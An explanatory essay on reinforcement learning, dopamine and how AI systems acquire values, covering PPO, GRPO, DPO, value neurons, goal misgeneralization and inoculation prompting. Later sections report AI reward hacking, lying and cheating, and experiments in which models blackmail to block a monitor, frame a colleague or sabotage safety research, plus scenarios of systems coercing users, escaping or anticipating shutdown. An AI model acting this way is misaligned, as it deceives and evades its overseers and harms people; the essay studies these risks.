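Behavior alone cannot determine what a person finds rewarding. Someone who always picks apples over pears may have a reward of 2 for apples and 1 for pears, or 200 and 100, or she may have the same reward for every fruit and pick apples out of habit. Someone who gives to charity may find it rewarding to relieve suffering or to win approval, and these motives lead to different behavior only when nobody is watching. Recordings from the hypothalamus could help to separate such explanations, so there is good reason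 to combine them with behavioral data.

Even a complete list of innate rewards might be hard to use. Byrnes does not expect each reward to match a word such as "altruism", because values emerge from a complicated interaction between innate rewards and learned ideas. He therefore wants research on how human social instincts work and on how to design reward functions for AI. He complains that researchers have always cared more about how to maximize a reward function than about what it should contain.

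### The "Era of Experience" exchange

In 2025 Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, published a preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. These systems would take their rewards from measurable signals in the world, such as exam results, profits or heart rates.

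Silver and Sutton also suggest steering such systems with a neural network that selects and combines the signals to suit a user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton argue that a little human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning and correct mistakes.

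Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the safety plan would fail. If reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, a system could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. If it depends on the user's reported satisfaction, the system could force her to say she was satisfied.

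One reader thought AI researchers would find this unconvincing, because a system could not coerce anyone early on, while its values were forming. This objection is strong if early training has lasting effects, as shard theorists think, but much weaker if the system keeps learning and its early training fades, as Byrnes thinks.

Even a good reward function might not be enough to make a planning system safe. The system judges an untried plan by the value its critic predicts, because the reward arrives only after it acts. If the critic is wrong about an ordinary plan, the next reward corrects it, but that correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to another computer and escaped.

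Developers usually deal with such problems by testing a system, turning it off if it misbehaves, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while, then fail suddenly once systems can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off. He thinks systems trained on Silver and Sutton's signals would also be indifferent to people by default. Watching someone wait in line for ice cream teaches you how to get ice cream without making you care whether he gets any. Byrnes argues that people care about each other because of innate social rewards, which nobody knows how to write for a machine.

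Byrnes also differed from Turner in discussions with readers. He thinks it would be easy to make a brain-like system earn a billion dollars honestly, at least while its developers could still control it. They could let it experience a reward button a few times, then promise more presses in return for the work. Turner's trash robot would not want the button, because its past rewards had strengthened thoughts about trash. But Turner advises keeping the button away from a system until it understands what pressing it would do, so he too thinks that early experience with the button could make a system want it.

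OpenAI's o3 model sometimes lied and cheated. In a comment on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes attributed this to a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without any new ideas. He added that he, Silver and Sutton were thinking of future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much larger role. Bad behavior from today's models is therefore only weak evidence for his forecast, and good behavior is not evidence against it.

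## Training language models without a critic, 2022 to 2026

Byrnes expects his analysis to apply, if anywhere, to actor-critic, model-based learners, and he leaves language models out. But developers trained language models with a critic for several years. By 2025 most researchers had replaced the critic with the average score of several answers to the same question, and some are now trying to bring the critic back.

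### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. In the first stage of training, developers feed it a vast amount of human writing and adjust its weights to make the token that came next more likely. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and, after "the cat sat on the", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2. The error for "mat" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the update raises its probability and lowers the total probability of the other tokens. This stage uses no reward. The model learns to continue text as its writers did, whether or not they were right or polite.

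The trained model is already a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so developers can continue training it by reward. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and an update makes the tokens of good answers more likely. For a math problem, a program can check the result and give 1 or 0. For a request such as "write a kind letter to my landlord", developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

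The model normally gets a score only when the answer is finished, perhaps thousands of tokens after the choice that decided the score. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's pole-balancing program had the same problem, because it got a failure signal only when the pole fell.

### Early training with a critic

In 2022 OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its method for the last stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had introduced in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is a policy gradient method. The basic update is

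$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model with weights θ gives to that answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to change the weights to make the answer more likely. $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline and η is the learning rate. As with Turner's trash robot, the difference $R - b$ acts as a multiplier.

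Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the updates. If one answer gets a reward of 10 and another gets 11, an update without a baseline pushes both up strongly, and the better one gains only from the small difference. With a baseline of 10.5, the multipliers are −0.5 and +0.5, so the update pushes the worse answer down and the better one up. The average direction of learning stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored.

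In PPO the baseline comes from a critic. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the critic as usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number, the predicted value of the text so far. PPO uses these predictions to give each token its own multiplier, calculated from the TD errors at that token and at later ones. The setting λ, which also appeared in the analysis of the two-step task, controls how much the later errors count. When λ is 0, the multiplier is the TD error at that token alone, and when λ is 1, it is the final reward minus the predicted value at that token. Early systems typically used 0.95.

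PPO also limits how much each update changes the model. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the answer, and the limit is 20%, raising that probability above 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further. Developers usually add a penalty, the KL term, for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

This takes a lot of memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models: the actor, the critic, the frozen copy and the reward model, although the actor and critic sometimes share weights.

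### An average instead of a critic

Policy gradient methods are older than PPO. Ronald Williams, who had worked with Sutton and Barto, published a family of them in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. They can use any baseline, including an average of past rewards. In 2024 researchers at the company Cohere argued that this simpler approach suited language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others, which keeps the baseline independent of that answer.

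DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a close relative in the same year, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO keeps most of PPO but subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) gives the formulas for a group of $G$ answers:

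$A_i = \dfrac{R_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \dfrac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\dfrac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \mu)^2}$

$A_i$ is the multiplier for answer $i$. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the multipliers are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely.

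| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Multiplier for a right answer | Multiplier for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A correct answer counts for more when most of the other answers to the same problem are wrong. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This means it gets no help with the problems it finds hardest, where every answer is wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term still changes the weights in these cases. It proposes setting such groups aside and updating the model once enough useful answers have accumulated.

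With the leave-one-out average, each right answer in the 1, 0, 0, 1 group has a baseline of 1/3, so its multiplier is 2/3, and each wrong answer gets −2/3. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO would give ±1/2, which is three quarters as much. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the two methods always differ by a constant factor like this, so including an answer in its own average does little harm. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the division distinguishes GRPO from other methods that use an average of sampled rewards.

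GRPO is popular in large part because it is convenient. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it lets developers hold two copies of the model (the policy and its reference) instead of three, because it needs no critic, and it avoids having to train a language model to predict reward, for which researchers have no established best practice. However, the model has to write many answers to each prompt, and training waits for the slowest of them.

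### Learning from preferences alone

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers proposed in 2023, trains a language model without a critic or a reward signal. It uses a fixed set of prompts, each with one answer that people preferred, $y_w$, and one they rejected, $y_l$.

The method starts from a known result. If a developer trains a model to earn reward but penalizes it for straying from a reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the model's own probabilities imply how likely a person is to prefer $y_w$:

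$p = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$

The sigmoid function gives a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Training raises $p$, and each update is proportional to $1 - p$. At first the model is identical to its reference, so $p$ is 0.5. Once $p$ reaches 0.9, the same pair moves the model only a fifth as much. In this sense DPO also learns from surprise, but only about which answer a person chose. The model doesn't generate its own answers during training and get feedback on them.

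### What the average has in common with a TD error

GRPO and TD learning both subtract an expected outcome from the actual one, and neither produces an update when the two are equal. Schultz's monkeys showed no dopamine response to juice that they fully expected, and GRPO likewise learns nothing from a problem that the model always solves.

A TD learner's expectation is a learned prediction that carries over from one experience to the next, whereas GRPO's is the average score of a handful of answers, which it uses once and then discards. GRPO also doesn't bootstrap, because it never corrects one prediction towards a later one, and it gives the entire answer a single score.

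For a three-step proof, a critic might predict a 0.5 chance of success after reading the problem, 0.7 after a sound first step, and 0.2 after a mistaken second step. The third step finishes the proof, which scores 0. In this example, the other proofs in the group average 0.5. The example omits the division by the standard deviation.

| Multiplier | Sound first step | Mistaken second step | Final step |
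|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, λ = 0 (the TD error) | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The TD error gives the sound step a positive signal, while the group average gives it the same negative signal as the mistake. Over many answers this partly evens out, because sound steps appear more often in proofs that succeed, but learning this way takes more answers. The TD error is only as good as the critic's predictions, though, while the group average needs only the scores.

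GRPO is closer to the Rescorla–Wagner rule than to TD learning because it works on whole trials, but the rats' expectation lasted from trial to trial and GRPO's does not. Even with PPO, language models differ from animals, because developers normally set the critic aside when training ends and the public talks only to the actor. In Herd's theory, by contrast, the critic keeps judging a person's plans throughout life.

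### The critic's return

Researchers had practical reasons to distrust critics. In *VAPO* (2025), a team at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-weight model on difficult math with ordinary PPO, and it scored 5 on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. The team attributed the low score partly to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave misleading predictions for unfinished ones.

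The usual λ of 0.95 made this worse. At that value, a token 100 steps before the end receives 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, of the final reward. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so for most of an answer the critic was learning from its own mistaken predictions. Bootstrapping can spread errors in any TD learner, but here almost none of the final reward reached those tokens to correct them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits an earlier method, VC-PPO, with identifying both faults.

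To fix this, ByteDance first trained the critic on finished answers from a frozen policy, and taught it from the real final reward, which means a λ of 1. For the actor, λ rises with the length of the answer. At 0.999, 90% of the final reward still reaches a token 100 steps back. With these and other changes, the score rose to 60.4, more than 10 points above DAPO, a successor of GRPO that has no critic and started from the same model. But the comparison is by number of updates, and each update takes more compute when developers also have to run a critic.

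Most researchers did not follow ByteDance at once. In August 2026 Venkatraman and colleagues, some of them at the French company Mistral AI, still described the field as having shifted to methods without critics. A month later, in *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) wrote that GRPO and its descendants dominate the training of language models on problems with checkable answers. They also listed eight recent methods that restore a critic. All eight still need the final reward of each answer and use the critic mainly as a better baseline.

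Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute the trouble with critics partly to requiring them to estimate value in a single step. Their critic reasons in words before giving an estimate, and they report better training with it than with an ordinary critic or no critic.

Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that they hide from the actor. When a model learned to solve sudoku puzzles, for example, its critic could see the completed grid. This critic did best, while an ordinary critic, which has to partly solve the puzzle to judge a move, did worse than the group average. Critics with extra information also did best in the other three comparisons. A second method starts from the group average and shifts towards the critic's predictions as they become more accurate. It beat the ordinary critic on all four sets of tasks, but did worse than the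 group average on sudoku. Both methods were tested only on models with about four billion weights, and the critics received more computing power than the group average.

Wen and colleagues' method comes closest to TD learning. They trained a small model to write proofs of olympiad problems. To avoid waiting for a full proof of up to 50,000 tokens, they cut a stored attempt at a random point and had the model write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic, which is the same model given a different prompt, predicted the score at the end of each continuation. The multiplier for each continuation was its predicted score minus the average of the 16 predictions. The critic then learned to predict this average at the point of the cut, so it corrected an earlier prediction towards later ones, as the TD learner did with the light and the tone.

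The method used the critic only for problems on which it had recently been accurate and which the model had solved at least once. For other problems, the continuations ran to the end and received a real score. The method passed GRPO's best result with about 40% of the computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.57% against GRPO's 18.50% on a test of 60 problems. The difference in peaks is about nine marks out of 420, so the saving in computation is more impressive. In a variant that used the critic on every problem once its average error was low, the score had fallen to 13.1% by step 40, against 15.3% with the problem-by-problem check. The check requires going through the same problems repeatedly, which developers with a very large supply of problems may not want to do.

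Wen and colleagues believe theirs is the first method that can train language models on checkable answers without using the final reward. But researchers who train language models to act over many turns had already used TD learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) names two such methods: AgentPRM, which learns a predicted value for each turn, and ArCHer, whose critic learns by TD updates.

Most of the methods in these papers were tested on open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The papers do not establish how companies train their flagship models, which may use a critic, a group average or some combination. In published research, training with a critic is now a minority approach, though several groups are reviving it. A forecast about AI values that assumes a critic trained by TD errors would fit some language models and not others, and the fit could change within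 a year.

### Value-like neurons in language models

A language model might also learn to predict its own success without anyone training a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used TD errors to train a probe, a small separate network, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probe's inputs were the model's "neurons", the single numbers in the list that the model passes from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues then removed the inputs that mattered least to the probe and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as all of them. They call these *value neurons*.

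Before the model starts writing, the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail in about 67% of pairs, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking by question length gives 62%. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe. Once the answer is complete, the probe's figure is mostly above 80%.

Next they tested a seven-billion-weight model on 500 math problems, setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%.

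| What they set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| The same number of random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that a probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by a standard method for finding important ones (Wanda) | 65.8% |

The effect varied by layer, with accuracy falling to 37.0% for layer 2 and 1.2% for layer 5. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero also lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8%, but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a hint that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

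Other explanations also fit. Each token in a long math solution depends on earlier ones, so a disturbance can build up, while a factual answer may take only a few words. Part of the network can also be essential to reasoning without representing how well the reasoning is going. Xu and colleagues acknowledge two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers may pick out different neurons, and the chosen neurons overlap with ones whose activity is unusually large. They tested several known kinds of high-activity neurons in layer 2, and none caused nearly as much damage. But they claim "causal evidence" in the abstract and only "preliminary insights" in their discussion of the experiments. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

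Their evidence for *dopamine neurons* is weaker. They estimated the TD error for each paragraph of a solution by having the model finish the solution many times from the start and end of that paragraph, then comparing the success rates. If the model succeeds in 40% of attempts from the start and 90% from the end, the error is about +0.5. A probe trained on the larger errors predicted them with an average correlation of 0.28 across layers. Individual neurons look more striking, such as one whose activation rose when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake, but such examples are easy to find among thousands of neurons. To test the probe in practice, the researchers had a model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, against 66.1% with random selection.

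Reward training probably did not create the value neurons. When Xu and colleagues compared a model trained only on text with two versions later trained by reward, the top 1% of value neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance. Finding value neurons in a model is therefore weak evidence of how developers trained it, as with the TD features in Llama.

The analogy with dopamine is also weaker than the names imply. Dopamine changes the connections between neurons, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers. A rise in the activity of one of these artificial neurons can therefore affect the rest of the answer but cannot train the model. Xu and colleagues say they chose the names for the neurons' role in computation and do not claim a biological match.

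### Dopamine without predicted value

Some neuroscientists have questioned how much animals need predicted values to learn actions. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, trained thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they learned to collect it faster, both by preparing for it (for example, by licking early) and by reacting more quickly once it arrived.

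Coddington and colleagues fitted two kinds of model, with the same number of parameters, to the behavior of nine mice. A REINFORCE-type model, which changes the policy directly, fitted better than one that learned to predict reward. In their more detailed model, the mouse learns from a *performance error*, the difference between how quickly it collected the water and how well it expected to do. Dopamine sets the learning rate, so a trial with a larger dopamine response changes behavior more, in whichever direction the performance error indicates. When they made the simulated dopamine signal carry the error instead, the model ended up collecting water more slowly.

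In the real mice, the size of the early dopamine response to water correlated (0.81) with how long a mouse took to collect it hundreds of trials later. It did not correlate with the later dopamine response to the tone, though one might expect it to if the early response had trained a prediction. Nine mice is a small sample for such a correlation. Coddington and colleagues also stimulated dopamine neurons at natural strengths and report several effects that fit their model but not value learning. Even a model with no reward predictions would need some expectation to learn from, and theirs uses expected performance. In that respect it is more like GRPO than like a TD learner, although the mouse's expectation is learned.

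*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) also describes a different dopamine signal, in mice trained to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain rose when a mouse turned towards the other side, and it barely responded to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that it signals an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it.

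The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the movement was still familiar. Giving a larger or smaller reward than expected did not significantly change the signal. Stimulating this dopamine at the moment of choice gradually biased the mice towards that choice over a session, whereas stimulating it at the outcome had no effect.

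For the action the animal takes, such an error is 1 minus the probability its habits gave that action, the same form as the 0.8 for "mat" in text prediction. Byrnes says that learning by imitating text has no counterpart in the brain. This result does not refute him, because the mouse learns to repeat its own actions, while the language model learns to copy other people's text. But it adds to the evidence that dopamine is involved in learning about more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards.

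Greenstreet and colleagues' mice could not have learned their task by repetition alone. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because that was what it had done before. A learner with an actor and a critic trained by reward prediction errors mastered the task, and adding action prediction errors made it learn faster. Experiments on the mice were consistent with this. Silencing the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and disrupted choices only once the mice were getting more than about 65% right. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error.

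## Why the same learning rule can produce different values

Suppose neuroscientists settled all their disputes about dopamine, and a company then trained an AI system with exactly the learning rule that brains use. The rule does not specify which outcomes earn reward, what the system experiences, how its network starts out or what that network can represent, and the company would also need to know all of these to predict what the system would care about.

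### The coin and the edge

A numerical example using the Rescorla–Wagner rule shows this. Suppose a coin always lies at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and a player who gets there receives a reward of 1. A learner treats the coin and the edge as two cues, like the light and the noise in Kamin's experiments. The edge is a tall wall and the coin is small, so the learner has a learning rate of 0.4 for the edge and 0.1 for the coin. The reward predictions for both cues start at 0.

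| Level | Error | Prediction for the coin afterwards | Prediction for the edge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| After many levels | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On every level, the prediction for the edge grows four times as much as the prediction for the coin. They settle at 0.8 for the edge and 0.2 for the coin, which add up to 1, so the learner predicts the reward perfectly on every level it has seen. If the designer then moves the coin away from the edge, the learner goes to the edge, because it predicts more reward there.

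The same rule gives other results when something else changes:

- If the learning rates are the other way round, the learner goes to the coin.
- If the learner first plays levels with a coin and no edge, until its prediction for the coin is 1, the edge gains nothing. This is Kamin's blocking.
- If the learner cannot see the coin at all, the edge ends up with the whole prediction of 1.

Changing the reward function may make no difference. If the designer rewards reaching the edge instead of getting the coin, the learner still ends with 0.2 and 0.8, because the edge and the coin always come together.

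A few levels without the coin would correct the learner. Suppose the coin is missing from 2 levels in every 100, so the learner reaches the edge and gets nothing. The first such level cuts the edge's prediction from 0.8 to 0.48. On the ordinary levels that follow, the two predictions add up to less than the reward, so both rise in proportion to their learning rates. The edge's prediction recovers only to 0.74, while the coin's rises to 0.26. After six levels without the coin, or about 300 levels in all, the coin has the higher prediction.

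### Learners that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used the game CoinRun, in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained the network with PPO, the actor-critic method that OpenAI also used for InstructGPT.

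The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when a learner keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

Simple success rates can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

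As in the worked example, a little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network was much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level during training and the agent then found coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety. A simulated mouse trained with its cheese near the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. The amount of variety a learner needs therefore depends on the task and the network, not just the learning rule.

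In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its rewards or experience favored color over shape, but it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. That preference must have come from the network and the way it learns from images.

The actor and the critic can also learn different things. In CoinRun, both learned from the same rewards on the same levels, and the critic predicted a high value at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. This is a problem for Herd's proposal that a person's values are roughly what her critic has learned to predict, because this critic's predictions suggested that the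 agent would stop at the wall.

Byrnes expects such mismatches in brain-like systems too, since many sets of predicted values fit the same history of reward. He also expects these systems to keep learning after release, which would correct some mistakes. In the worked example, three visits to an edge without a coin would lower the value predicted for the edge from 0.8 to 0.17, below the coin's 0.2. Langosco's networks could not recover this way because their training had ended. Continued learning also doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

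### Voles, salt and twins

Two species of vole, a small rodent, provide a rougher version of the same comparison. Prairie voles form lasting pairs. After living and mating with a partner for a day, a prairie vole usually huddles with that partner rather than a stranger. Meadow voles, a closely related species, usually show no such preference. Both species have dopamine neurons that send fibers to the ventral striatum, and prairie voles need dopamine there to form the bond. When researchers block one type of dopamine receptor in that region, mated prairie voles do not come to prefer their partners.

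One known difference involves vasopressin, a hormone that helps animals recognize each other. Prairie voles have many more vasopressin receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the ventral striatum. In 2004, researchers used a virus to give male meadow voles extra receptors there, and these males then preferred their partners much as prairie voles do.

The comparison is imperfect because the two species also differ in how many dopamine receptors of each type they have, and nobody has shown that their dopamine neurons follow identical rules. The chemistry is also more complicated than it looked, since researchers reported in 2023 that prairie voles formed pairs without working receptors for oxytocin, a related hormone that many scientists had thought essential. Still, knowing only how dopamine trains a vole would not have been enough to predict which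 species forms pairs.

An animal can even change what it pursues without learning anything new. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. A standard TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it unexpectedly good.

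Millidge and colleagues propose that animals learn a separate predicted value $V_i$ for each kind of reward, using ordinary TD learning, and then weight each one by the present need for it, $m_i$:

$V = \sum_i m_i V_i$

Suppose the sweet lever has a predicted value of 1 for sugar, and the salt lever 1 for salt. A well-fed rat might weight sugar at 1 and salt at −2, so it prefers the sweet lever. If salt deprivation changes the weight for salt to 3, the salt lever is worth 3 and the rat goes there, although neither prediction has changed. As a preliminary test, Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. Some neurons responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice, as the model predicts, but the sample is tiny. Planning could also explain the rats' behavior. Under either explanation, knowing everything the rats had learned would not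 have been enough to predict which lever they would approach.

In people, the main evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a trait goes with genetic differences by doubling the gap between the two correlations:

$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$

For example, if the correlation between twins' political attitudes is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, the heritability is 0.4, which is about what researchers find for political values. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and her colleagues combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had little effect.

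Shard theory claims that people build their values from simple rewards, and heritable attitudes don't refute this. Critics argue that if attitudes to religion or justice are partly heritable, genes must do more than make things like sugar pleasant.

Suppose one pair of identical twins inherits learning rates of 0.1 for coins and 0.4 for edges, and another pair inherits the reverse. The first pair will grow up to love edges and the second to love coins. A twin study would find that loving edges is highly heritable, although no one was born with a concept of an edge. Genes could similarly affect politics by making novelty a little more rewarding for some people than for others.

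Heritability is a bigger problem for predicting people's values from their learning rule and upbringing. People presumably all learn by much the same rule, and siblings share many experiences, but they still develop different values, partly for genetic reasons. The small effect of the family also fits Byrnes's doubts about the influence of childhood better than Pope and Turner's emphasis on early experience.

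### Changing only the instructions

Language models allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can train the same model twice and change only one thing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created a situation much like the coin and the edge. They rewrote the answers to short math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, meaning they continued its training on this narrow set of examples. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions.

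Next they trained a fresh copy on the same answers, but with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. When they tested this copy without the sentence, it answered in English and still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that spoke Spanish in ordinary letters. Tan and colleagues call the method *inoculation prompting*.

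Their explanation resembles Kamin's account of blocking. The instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. For example, if the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the error for that word from 0.98 to 0.1.

They then applied the method to a more serious problem, *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Tan and colleagues reproduced this with insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and even harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all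 three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit. For insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

One of their experiments shows the effect of the starting network. They first taught a small model to answer in capitals when its instructions called it Alice and in Spanish when they called it Bob. Prompts that relied on such a taught association worked as inoculations only after this training, even though the later examples, the prompt and the training rule were the same each time.

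### From cheating to wider misconduct

The models in these experiments learned by imitation, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect with training by reward. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a model that learned *reward hacking* (gaming its scores) on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling the model during training that such hacking was acceptable largely prevented this spread to other behavior.

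Jose and Stastny built their own version with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used GRPO to train it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured its behavior in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent a system that would monitor it from being installed. In another, as a trading assistant, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Higher scores on their combined measure mean worse behavior.

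| Before and during the same kind of training by reward | Result |
|---|---|
| No additional text | Models cheated, and scored 0.25 to 0.36 for misconduct |
| A training prompt saying that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior" | Models cheated, but scored about as well as models that never learned to |
| Earlier training on 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers | Models cheated, and scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct |

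The invented documents seemed to work at first, as the model praised reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after training by reward, it scored worse than the models that had never seen the documents, and the two groups' scores did not overlap across nine runs. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and wickedness instead of breaking it.

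They had more success creating a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. They trained another copy of the model on 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions this way. After this copy learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions appealed to consequences much more often. The same training by reward had no such effect on the original model, so the documents changed how that training affected the model's ethical answers. The study used only one model and one set of problems, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to others.

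### Cheating that did not spread

Other groups found that learning to cheat does not always change a model's character. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiments with four open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Two runs of one small model, which differed only in their random seed, framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Chance made a large difference even though the learning rule, rewards, examples and starting model were the same.

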